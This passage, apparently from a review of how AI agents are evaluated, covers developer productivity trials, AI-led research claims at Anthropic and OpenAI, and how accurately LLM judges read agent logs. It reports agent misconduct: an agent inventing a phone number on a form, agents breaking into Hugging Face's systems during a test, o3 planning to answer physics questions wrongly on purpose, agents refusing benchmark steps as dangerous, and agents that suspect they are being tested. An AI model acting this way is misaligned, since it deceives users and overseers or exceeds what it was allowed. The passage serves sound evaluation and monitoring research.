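The logs were more informative than the successful outcome. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help, and nobody noticed until later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building and submitting the app and the rest to checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent moved these checks to sub-agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshots had obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval, like acceptance by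 a conference, was a rough measure of quality.

### What a few closely read runs can establish

One success proves that an agent can do a task under the conditions of the test. This can be a useful warning. The researchers told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because others could use agents to flood the store with apps. But one success is very little evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. The flight-delay study showed that a few runs aren't enough to rank models reliably either.

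A failure is harder to interpret, since the model, the scaffold or the budget could be responsible. Logs can narrow down the cause. The TabPFN agent's logs show that it had money and time left when it stopped, so a lack of resources can't explain why it didn't try another approach. Only another run could show whether a better scaffold would have prompted it to continue. Even careful readers can miss things in such long logs, especially when sub-agents write most of the text, as in the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined.

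Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for this kind of test:

- State which ability the test measures. Claude agents built a C compiler for about $20,000, and observers disagreed about how impressive it was, partly because some compared it with earlier AI work and others with professional compilers.
- Record when, why and how people intervened. Counting the OpenClaw crash as a fault in the infrastructure was a judgment, and readers can dispute it only because the researchers reported it.
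- Analyse the logs and publish them. For the shadow evaluations, the team withheld the detailed logs of the TabPFN run because the original paper was not yet public, so outsiders could not check that part of the analysis.
- Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags unusual actions. In AI Village, a long-running public experiment, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
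- Do a trial run first. Two trials of the app task exposed problems in the setup that could otherwise have spoiled the main run.
- Report the cost with the result, because many agents achieve more with a larger budget. Where possible, researchers should also report the success rate at a given cost, since a single success may have followed many expensive failures.

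## Evidence from working companies and developers

Even open-world evaluations use tasks that researchers choose, but companies and software developers use agents in their own work every day. Several studies try to measure how much this helps. Most of the evidence concerns how long work takes or how much of it comes from AI. Little of it concerns whether the work is correct, which is what an engineer needs to know to judge a message such as "done, 84.1%".

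### Two trials with experienced developers

METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, 16 experienced developers each completed about 16 issues (bug fixes and other changes) from their normal work on large, mature open-source projects. For each issue, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The same developers worked with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers can't explain the result.

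*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes developers who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up. The slowdown figure is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. The developers' mistake is still relevant because many newer estimates depend on people's impressions of how much time they save.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results the following February:

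| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit of AI, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

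This kind of selection can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10% instead of 26%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, found some support for this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

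In the second trial, METR also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Some did not finish the tasks METR assigned them to do without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A training job raises the same difficulty, since an engineer may spend ten minutes writing instructions and then wait ten hours. METR believes that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

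Both trials measured speed. Some developers in the second trial said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they used AI. A shorter time therefore doesn't always mean they did the same work faster.

### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

Since fewer developers will work without AI, a METR researcher tried to estimate time savings from logs alone. The exploratory analysis by METR (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher calculated:

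time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

To measure the time spent with AI, the researcher counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message, counting each window once even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, GPT-4o first summarised the agent's actions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results. The researcher told GPT-5 to give no credit for failed work, abandoned work or setting up agents.

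If someone types messages in six windows, and GPT-5 estimates that the results would have taken five hours by hand, the factor is 5. The seven staff members' factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others.

The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Leaving it out would reduce a factor of 5 to about 2.7. The extra work may have had some value, but probably less than its estimated time suggests.

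The transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. Someone who works at four times the normal speed for half the day and at normal speed for the other half gets only 2.5 times as much done. Epoch AI also calls its similar estimate for the code of OpenAI's Codex an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

GPT-5's estimates are another source of error. When the researcher compared them with 34 human estimates, they were within a factor of two to three on average. The correlation was high (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but correlation does not detect consistent overestimation, and GPT-5 gave longer times than people in most cases. Staff members who estimated their own speedup all gave lower figures than the transcript method. If they overestimated AI's help, as developers did in the 2025 trial, the true speedup was even lower.

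The estimate of time spent with AI may also be too low. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the total, while a message that takes a few seconds to write adds ten minutes. An engineer who starts a training job in the evening and sends one message about it in the morning would be counted as spending 20 minutes on it.

The method measures speed and mostly assumes that the work is correct. GPT-5 is instructed to treat a task as successful if the user moves on to a new topic without complaint. If an engineer believed a false report of 84.1% and moved on, the task would therefore add to the estimated time savings. Human review of a sample of the finished work would show how often this happens.

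### From code volume to research output

Companies often publish how much work they produce because volume is easy to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate the effect on researchers' output. If the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in all of his models.

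That assumption matters a great deal because if agents use twice as many lines for the same function, eight times the code is only four times the functionality. Some of it may also be work nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

In a survey described in May, METR (2026) asked respondents directly about AI's usefulness, separating speed (the difference in how long tasks take) from value (what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable). The distinction helps when AI encourages people to do more low-value work. But respondents still have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI.

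### What Anthropic means by "led"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic presents the figure as a measure of how much AI is building its own successors.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the estimate uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works entirely by itself). Claude leads a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, but more than 90% had reached at least the level where people and AI collaborate.

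Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 to compile about 15,000 tasks in model development. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

Using Claude both to investigate and to evaluate made it practical to cover so many tasks, but the two instances may miss the same errors. If an agent exaggerates its part in a project in its report, the investigating model may repeat the exaggeration and the evaluator may accept it. People who know the projects could test this by using the original logs to rate a random sample of tasks, without seeing Claude's ratings.

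The cutoff also affects the trend, because a category that moves from close collaboration to level 4 can raise the share at once, even if the researchers' day changes little. If the ratings are sound, the rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that the way Anthropic works has changed, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable.

The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, which is closest to a measure of volume. A task can count as led by Claude even if a person later finds a mistake in it. Anthropic also monitors agents' behaviour, but its systems look for dangerous actions, so they may not flag an experiment with a wrong conclusion. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

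An earlier Anthropic experiment came closer to measuring the quality of Claude's decisions by comparing its choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Agreement is an imperfect measure because the researcher may have made the wrong choice.

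### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Outsiders can check few of these figures because, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR tried to improve on this by placing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

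METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

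With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be consistent with one large jump and otherwise steady progress.

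METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what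 was missing.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment for the assessment, but one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Even with these limits, the access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Outsiders with only the public version could not have seen how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review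 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The assessment measures the speed of progress, which differs from the speed of individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the second should be much higher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her simple model treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important to finding better training methods:

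rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires discoveries to come two to three times as fast. If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the required labour to about ten times the original amount, because discoveries become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

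The result depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. With an exponent of 0.5 on labour, Cotra's formula requires about six times the labour to make discoveries 2.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7 it would require just under four times the labour, and with 0.3 about 21 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but this agreement is weak support. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

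An engineer can't use the doubling or the estimate of labour to predict how often a delegated training job will be right, because neither measures correctness. A company can make faster progress even with agents that often fail, if its staff catch the failures easily.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

OpenAI's best-known claim of this kind is its July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had independently post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the stage after the initial training on large amounts of text, when developers teach a model particular skills and behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" in Codex. Sol was to find the right training configurations, choose processors, launch the training script and verify that everything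 was running correctly.

OpenAI employee Jason Liu later clarified that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this work would have taken two researchers perhaps another two weeks. The task was therefore quite different from PostTrainBench, which gives agents no starter code.

OpenAI published a partly redacted image of the prompt. That shows what the researcher asked for but not what Sol did. An outsider would need other records to check the claim:

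| Part of the claim | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Sol found the right configuration | the files that existed beforehand and every change Sol made to them |
| Sol worked independently | the full prompt, every later message from a person, and any manual restarts or edits |
| The training ran correctly | job outputs and exit codes, including those of failed launches |
| The result was good | scores for Sol's checkpoint and one trained by researchers, on tests Sol could not see |
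| Sol saved two researchers two weeks | time records from similar jobs done without Sol |

The first two records would show how much of the work was Sol's, and might have prevented the confusion Liu had to clear up. OpenAI could let an evaluator inspect both records under a confidentiality agreement if it did not want to publish its training methods. Without them, the announcement is good evidence that OpenAI trusts Sol with this kind of job, but weak evidence of how well Sol did it or whether it could do so every time.

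OpenAI's other figures mainly concern volume. Average daily token output per active researcher more than doubled from the previous peak, and agents' token use grew about 22-fold in six months. The company acknowledges that these figures don't directly measure research progress. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal set of research tasks, which is closer to a measure of ability. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

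### A training loop that ran the wrong code

Incidents give more direct evidence about correctness because someone has usually traced a particular fault to its cause. In an account published by O'Reilly, a practitioner describes leaving an agent to improve a small model's training script overnight. The agent could edit one file, `train.py`, and each experiment trained the model for five minutes. The agent kept the change in Git if the validation loss improved and otherwise went back to the previous version.

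By morning, the agent had run 40 experiments. It kept nine changes and discarded 28, and the other three experiments crashed. Validation loss fell by 5.9%, and peak memory use fell from 44 GB to 17 GB. A completion report with these numbers would have made the run look successful.

Experiments 30 to 38 had produced no improvement, so the practitioner started reading the logs. A linter, a program that automatically checks and tidies code, had been changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the file and before the experiment ran. The agent never noticed because it checked the differences recorded in Git but not the file that the computer used. Every experiment after some point had used a learning rate that the agent had not chosen.

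The fault did not crash the program or produce implausible numbers, but it could have misled the agent, because a result obtained with a rate of 0.3 may have had to beat an earlier best obtained with 0.5. The practitioner estimates that the fault wasted about four hours of computing. The linter's role in the plateau is less clear, since the agent may also have run out of good ideas. Rerunning the discarded experiments with the intended rate would help settle this.

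The incident also shows a weakness in the common practice of storing each result with its Git version. That record would have pointed to a file with the wrong learning rate. The practitioner plans to check the file's integrity before every experiment. Hashing `train.py` immediately before the run and comparing the hash with that of the Git version would have exposed the change. Having the program print its settings at startup would give further protection.

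The same practitioner had earlier asked agents to repair 15 sets of reusable instructions for Claude Code. The agents rewrote 13, but a manual review found that three of the new versions were worse in some way. In one, an agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had documented why the step was there. Both cases come from one person's experience, so they can't show how common such faults are.

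### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Agent records can also help explain much larger failures. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an investigation, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers.

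METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Such investigations concern correctness in a broad sense, including whether agents stayed within the limits of their task. Hugging Face's server records could help establish which systems the agents reached. Investigators also need the agents' messages, tool calls and written reasoning to work out how the agents coordinated and what they appeared to be trying to achieve.

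## How accurately logs can be read

Agent logs are often too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use language models, known as LLM judges, to search them for particular behaviour. METR does this to look for cheating. These judges can mislabel logs. Before an engineer relies on a finding such as "no sign of test data in the training set", someone has to estimate how often the judge misses that fault and how often it raises a false alarm.

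### From a question to a tested rubric

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed instructions for this work, and Kirgis and colleagues condense it into four principles. Both start with the purpose of the analysis, which determines which errors matter. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database should worry most about missed cases, since a person can check the flagged ones. An evaluator who wants to know how common a behaviour is, or whether it causes failures, has to control both missed cases and false alarms.

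The next step is to confirm that the logs are complete enough for the question. A judge needs the full instructions to recognise cheating, and relating a behaviour to success requires the result of each run. Dubois and colleagues also removed unfinished runs from their example. That is reasonable when the infrastructure failed, but it hides failures if the agent kept the run from finishing.

Someone has to read logs before writing rules to classify them. Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and the scores were unexpectedly low. In the logs of low-scoring runs, agents declined steps as too dangerous. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed many refusals, because models word them differently. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial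 refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal.

A rubric needs to define each category and give examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. Dubois and colleagues advise asking the judge to explain its answer before giving a label and to cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the log. Some of their early judges started solving the hacking challenge instead of grading the attempt, so the prompt had to state explicitly that the task was grading.

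People then label a sample of logs, ideally without seeing the judge's answers. The sample should include logs that the judge did not flag, so that people can find cases it missed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using logs that played no part in writing the rubric. The refusal judge chose the correct category out of the four 99.0% of the time, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the labels. The team then widened the definition of indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same logs, so it had no evidence from new logs that the change helped.

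The last step is to relate the labels to outcomes. If nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, for example, it can't have inflated the score much. Suppose a judge finds that agents repeated their experiments with several seeds in 50 of 200 runs. Of those 50 runs, 30 succeeded (60%), compared with 60 of the other 150 (40%). The risk ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. This doesn't prove that using several seeds helps, since stronger models may use several seeds and succeed more often. Kirgis and colleagues recommend controlling for the model and the task, and making causal claims only after an experiment or something close to one. Random labelling errors usually pull the ratio towards 1, so a poor judge can hide a real relationship.

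### How often judges agree with people

Kirgis and colleagues audited τ-bench's airline tasks and compared two judges with their own manual review, which had found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that the manual review also found faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Sound tasks flagged |
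|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 12 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 9 of 25 |
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 4 of 25 |

The judges flagged almost every faulty task, but also a third to a half of the sound ones. Half of the tasks were faulty, so flagging all 50 would have given a precision of 0.5, and GPT-5's 0.66 is a modest improvement. The manual review is also an imperfect standard, since a second human team matched it on only 41 tasks, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 40. Kirgis and colleagues also checked the tasks manually after the judges had produced a first set of labels, which may have increased agreement between the two. Both judges date from 2025 and were used to find faulty tasks, so these figures don't show how accurately a current model would find leaked data in a training log.

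How accurately judges read a log depends on the question and the log's length. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled 200 samples of coding agents' work. Judges agreed strongly with them on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action across a long log. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges' accuracy was fairly stable on records shorter than 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most for judges that had to read two records at once and choose the better one. Splitting a long log into pieces helps, but a judge that sees one piece at a time can miss contradictions between them.

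Judges can do well on simpler verdicts, such as whether a run passed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, the best judge agreed with human annotators on this almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The benchmark's judge passed only 2 of the 56 runs that people had marked as failures, but it failed 12 of the 44 that they had marked as passes.

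An evaluator also can't assume that a judge tested on one agent's logs will be equally accurate on another's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues this formally and recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's logs. For example, if a judge relies on written admissions to detect cheating, an agent that writes little will look more honest than one that explains everything.

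### High recall without detection

Recall alone can be misleading, because a judge that flags everything never misses a fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk to measure this. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of those runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The correct labels were therefore known without anyone reading the logs.

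Four categories of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply couldn't detect them. A small judge model with only this information still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals at the same rate. Its true detection rate, the flag rate on faulty copies minus the rate on their clean originals, was therefore zero. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults in those categories and none of the 100 clean runs.

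Mohammadi used small models that run on a single workstation, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current judges perform. The method is more useful, because an engineer could copy a clean training log, edit the copy to show test data entering the training set, and see whether the judge's answer changes.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that agents trained on test data in 1% of 10,000 runs, and that a judge catches 90% of these cases but also flags 5% of clean runs:

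| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on test data | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Kirgis and colleagues expect an evaluator to have little trouble checking rare incidents by hand, but that depends on the false-alarm rate. At 5%, only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are right, and someone has to read all 585 logs to find them. At 0.1%, there would be about 100 flags, and 90% would be right.

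Showing that a judge has a low false-alarm rate takes many clean logs. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags could be correct.

The share of flagged runs is also a bad estimate of how common the behaviour is. In the example the judge flags 5.85% of runs, nearly six times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. For flagged behaviour it becomes:

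true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. The correction estimates how many runs are faulty but not which ones.

The formula also requires accurate error rates. It would give 2.2% if the evaluator had estimated the false-alarm rate at 4%, and 0.4% if the estimate had been 5.5%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 logs that people have checked and found clean. For a behaviour this rare, an evaluator may do better to use the judge only to select logs for people to read, and to report the confirmed cases as a minimum. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining error can make the worse one appear better.

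### The corrupted calculator

These calculations assume that people can tell which labels are correct. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested this by having eight models solve school arithmetic problems with a calculator. A program altered 15% of the calculator's results, often by just 1 or 2, so the researchers could compare the correct value, the value the calculator returned, and the value the model used next.

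In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and got the right final answer. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. One automatic detector correctly recorded that the wrong value had not spread. Another checked for repeated calculations and recorded that the model had not verified the result. This label was correct under the detector's rule, but a reader who saw only the label might conclude that the model had trusted the calculator. Where the log showed which value the model had used, silent overrides made up 10% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

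The verification detector also made the opposite mistake by counting any repeated calculation as a check, so it recorded an agent stuck in a loop as verifying its work. When one of the researchers reviewed 81 logs, the detector's labels matched the reviewer's on 67 of them, or 83%. But the reviewer had found no verification in 75 of the logs, so labeling every log as having no verification would have matched on 93%.

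Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each says "yes":

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Observed agreement was 83%, and about 76% was expected by chance, so κ is 0.29.

The reviewer could see the automatic labels, so two further annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing them. The annotators agreed with each other about verification on 30 of the 40, which again gives a κ of 0.29. With so few logs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. They agreed on all 40 logs about whether the final answer was correct, so the difficulty was specific to verification. The two human teams that looked for faulty airline tasks had a κ of 0.64, calculated with the same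 formula.

The detectors in this study were simple rules. A language model might apply a subtler definition, but it could not settle what the definition should be. People may disagree about whether a silent correction counts as verification, or whether it is enough to say that a result looks wrong without recalculating it. Until the rubric covers such cases, a higher score for the model may only mean that its labels match one annotator's interpretation.

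A second experiment suggests that checking on easy tasks doesn't predict checking on harder ones. Adeniji and colleagues gave five of the models chemistry questions whose answers depended on energies retrieved from a database. When the database returned a wrong value, the models used it in 97% of the cases where the log showed what happened. Three of the models had repeated 41% to 70% of the corrupted calculator operations in the arithmetic test, but none repeated any in the chemistry test. The numbers and the size of the errors differed between the tests, so the exact change means little. But an agent that reads an accuracy of 84.1% from an evaluation script is in a similar position to the models in the chemistry test, because it can't work out the right answer without a tool.

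### Five labels for every step

The most detailed published analysis of a single research run is by Pilditch and colleagues. They built Transect, which shows an agent's activities, token use and sub-agents on one timeline. Their example is the 13-million-token run mentioned earlier, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the TabPFN question from the shadow evaluations. The main agent produced 580 outputs.

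Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge. For each of the 580 outputs, it read the text, the tool calls and up to three outputs on either side, then chose one of ten research activities or "other". It did this five times per output, and the most common label became the final one. All five labels were the same for 474 outputs (82%). Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 for "reflecting" and 27 for interpreting evidence. In both hypothesising steps, the agent had already proposed its method and was planning theoretical results to support it.

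Unanimity shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its label is right. Consistency matters because a label that changes from one reading to the next deserves little trust. However, a judge that misreads the definition of hypothesising will probably misread it all five times. In Mohammadi's tests, one small model flagged every clean run and nearly every faulty one, so its verdicts were consistent but useless for telling the two apart. A majority vote over three readings by a better model brought no measurable gain over a single reading. Using judges from different companies can expose some errors, but different models may make the same mistakes. Pilditch and colleagues also distinguish consistency from validity, and say that only an outside standard, such as independent human labels, would establish whether the labels are valid.

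The two hypothesising labels are also weak evidence that the agent rarely formed hypotheses. Each output could have only one label, so an idea that came up while the agent was debugging would count as debugging. The labels leave out the sub-agents, which generated most of the tokens. The agent may also have formed ideas it never wrote down.

In a second measurement, Pilditch and colleagues used a separate set of labels to attribute tokens to activities, including those of sub-agents. Developing solutions accounted for about 22,000 tokens, while writing and reviewing the paper accounted for 10.7 million. This also makes a large amount of hidden hypothesising less likely, though the same judge produced both sets of labels. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they read the logs of the shadow evaluations.

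Human review could set an upper bound on how many cases the judge missed. If an expert read 60 random outputs from the other 578 and found no hypothesising, the upper bound under the 3/n rule would still be about 5%, or about 29 missed cases. Lowering it to a few cases would require reading most of the main agent's outputs.

### What an agent leaves unwritten

The silent overrides also show why an agent's written reasoning is incomplete evidence. The model used 6 instead of 5, but the log doesn't include the reason. The model may not have written it down, or it may have noted the error in text that the researchers never received, because some providers don't return a model's full reasoning.

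The text can also describe a check that didn't happen. In three of Claude Opus 4.8's first 30 runs, the detector found a phrase such as "double-check" or "verify" but no repeated calculation. The model may have checked the result without writing out the calculation, but the log doesn't show whether it did.

Reasoning can still reveal things that actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would be penalised. The answers alone would have looked like ignorance. A written plan to break a rule is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of good conduct.

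### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The log will then accurately record unrepresentative behaviour, which better judges can't fix. The clues that reveal a test can be easy to overlook. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later.

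Dubois and colleagues provide a judge prompt for finding remarks about a "test" or "scenario" and noting whether they appear only in the model's reasoning. Such remarks show that the model considered whether it was being tested, but not that this changed its behaviour. A model may suspect a test without writing so. The researchers suggest comparing logs from evaluations with logs from real use, and they list detecting test awareness among the field's open questions.

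A stronger check would be to run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the agent's behaviour. Logs of the agent's ordinary training jobs are also useful to an engineer, because they record the behaviour that matters even if nobody can rule out that the agent suspected a test.

### Cost and the problem of judging the judge

One objection to log analysis is that having a strong model read million-token logs several times while researchers refine a rubric costs money that could pay for more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge needs to read each log only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its context at every step. They also argue that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

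Reading logs is better for finding out why an agent failed or whether it cheated, while more runs are better for estimating how often it succeeds. An evaluator with a small budget can save money by using ordinary programs to find error messages, crashes and timeouts, and paying for a judge only where the question requires interpretation.

The other objection is that a judge is also a fallible model, so each evaluation needs another to check it, without end. Kirgis and colleagues answer that an imperfect judge can still provide useful information, and that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The results on narrow checks support them, but those on long logs and instruction-following suggest that the judge's advantage shrinks when the question is about the whole run.

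Evaluators can end the regress of judges checking judges by comparing a judge's findings with planted faults, whose locations they know. They can also use human labels, but only where people agree on what they are labelling. Adeniji and colleagues' annotators did not agree on what counted as verification. In such cases, evaluators can ask narrower questions that can be answered from the log, such as whether the agent repeated the calculation and which value it used afterwards.

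## Records that let a claim be checked

Narrow questions about a run are easier to answer if the system saves the relevant evidence while the agent works. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 collect this evidence automatically, and some reject results that lack it.

### Why a success message is not enough

The simplest evidence that a job worked is an exit code of 0, but such success signals can be misleading. For *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) prepared an experiment in which sixteen agents would search a database of 12,499 porous crystals for the best one to store methane. Two trial agents first ran for 65.5 hours to test the set-up and exposed more than a dozen faults in which a success signal referred to the wrong object.

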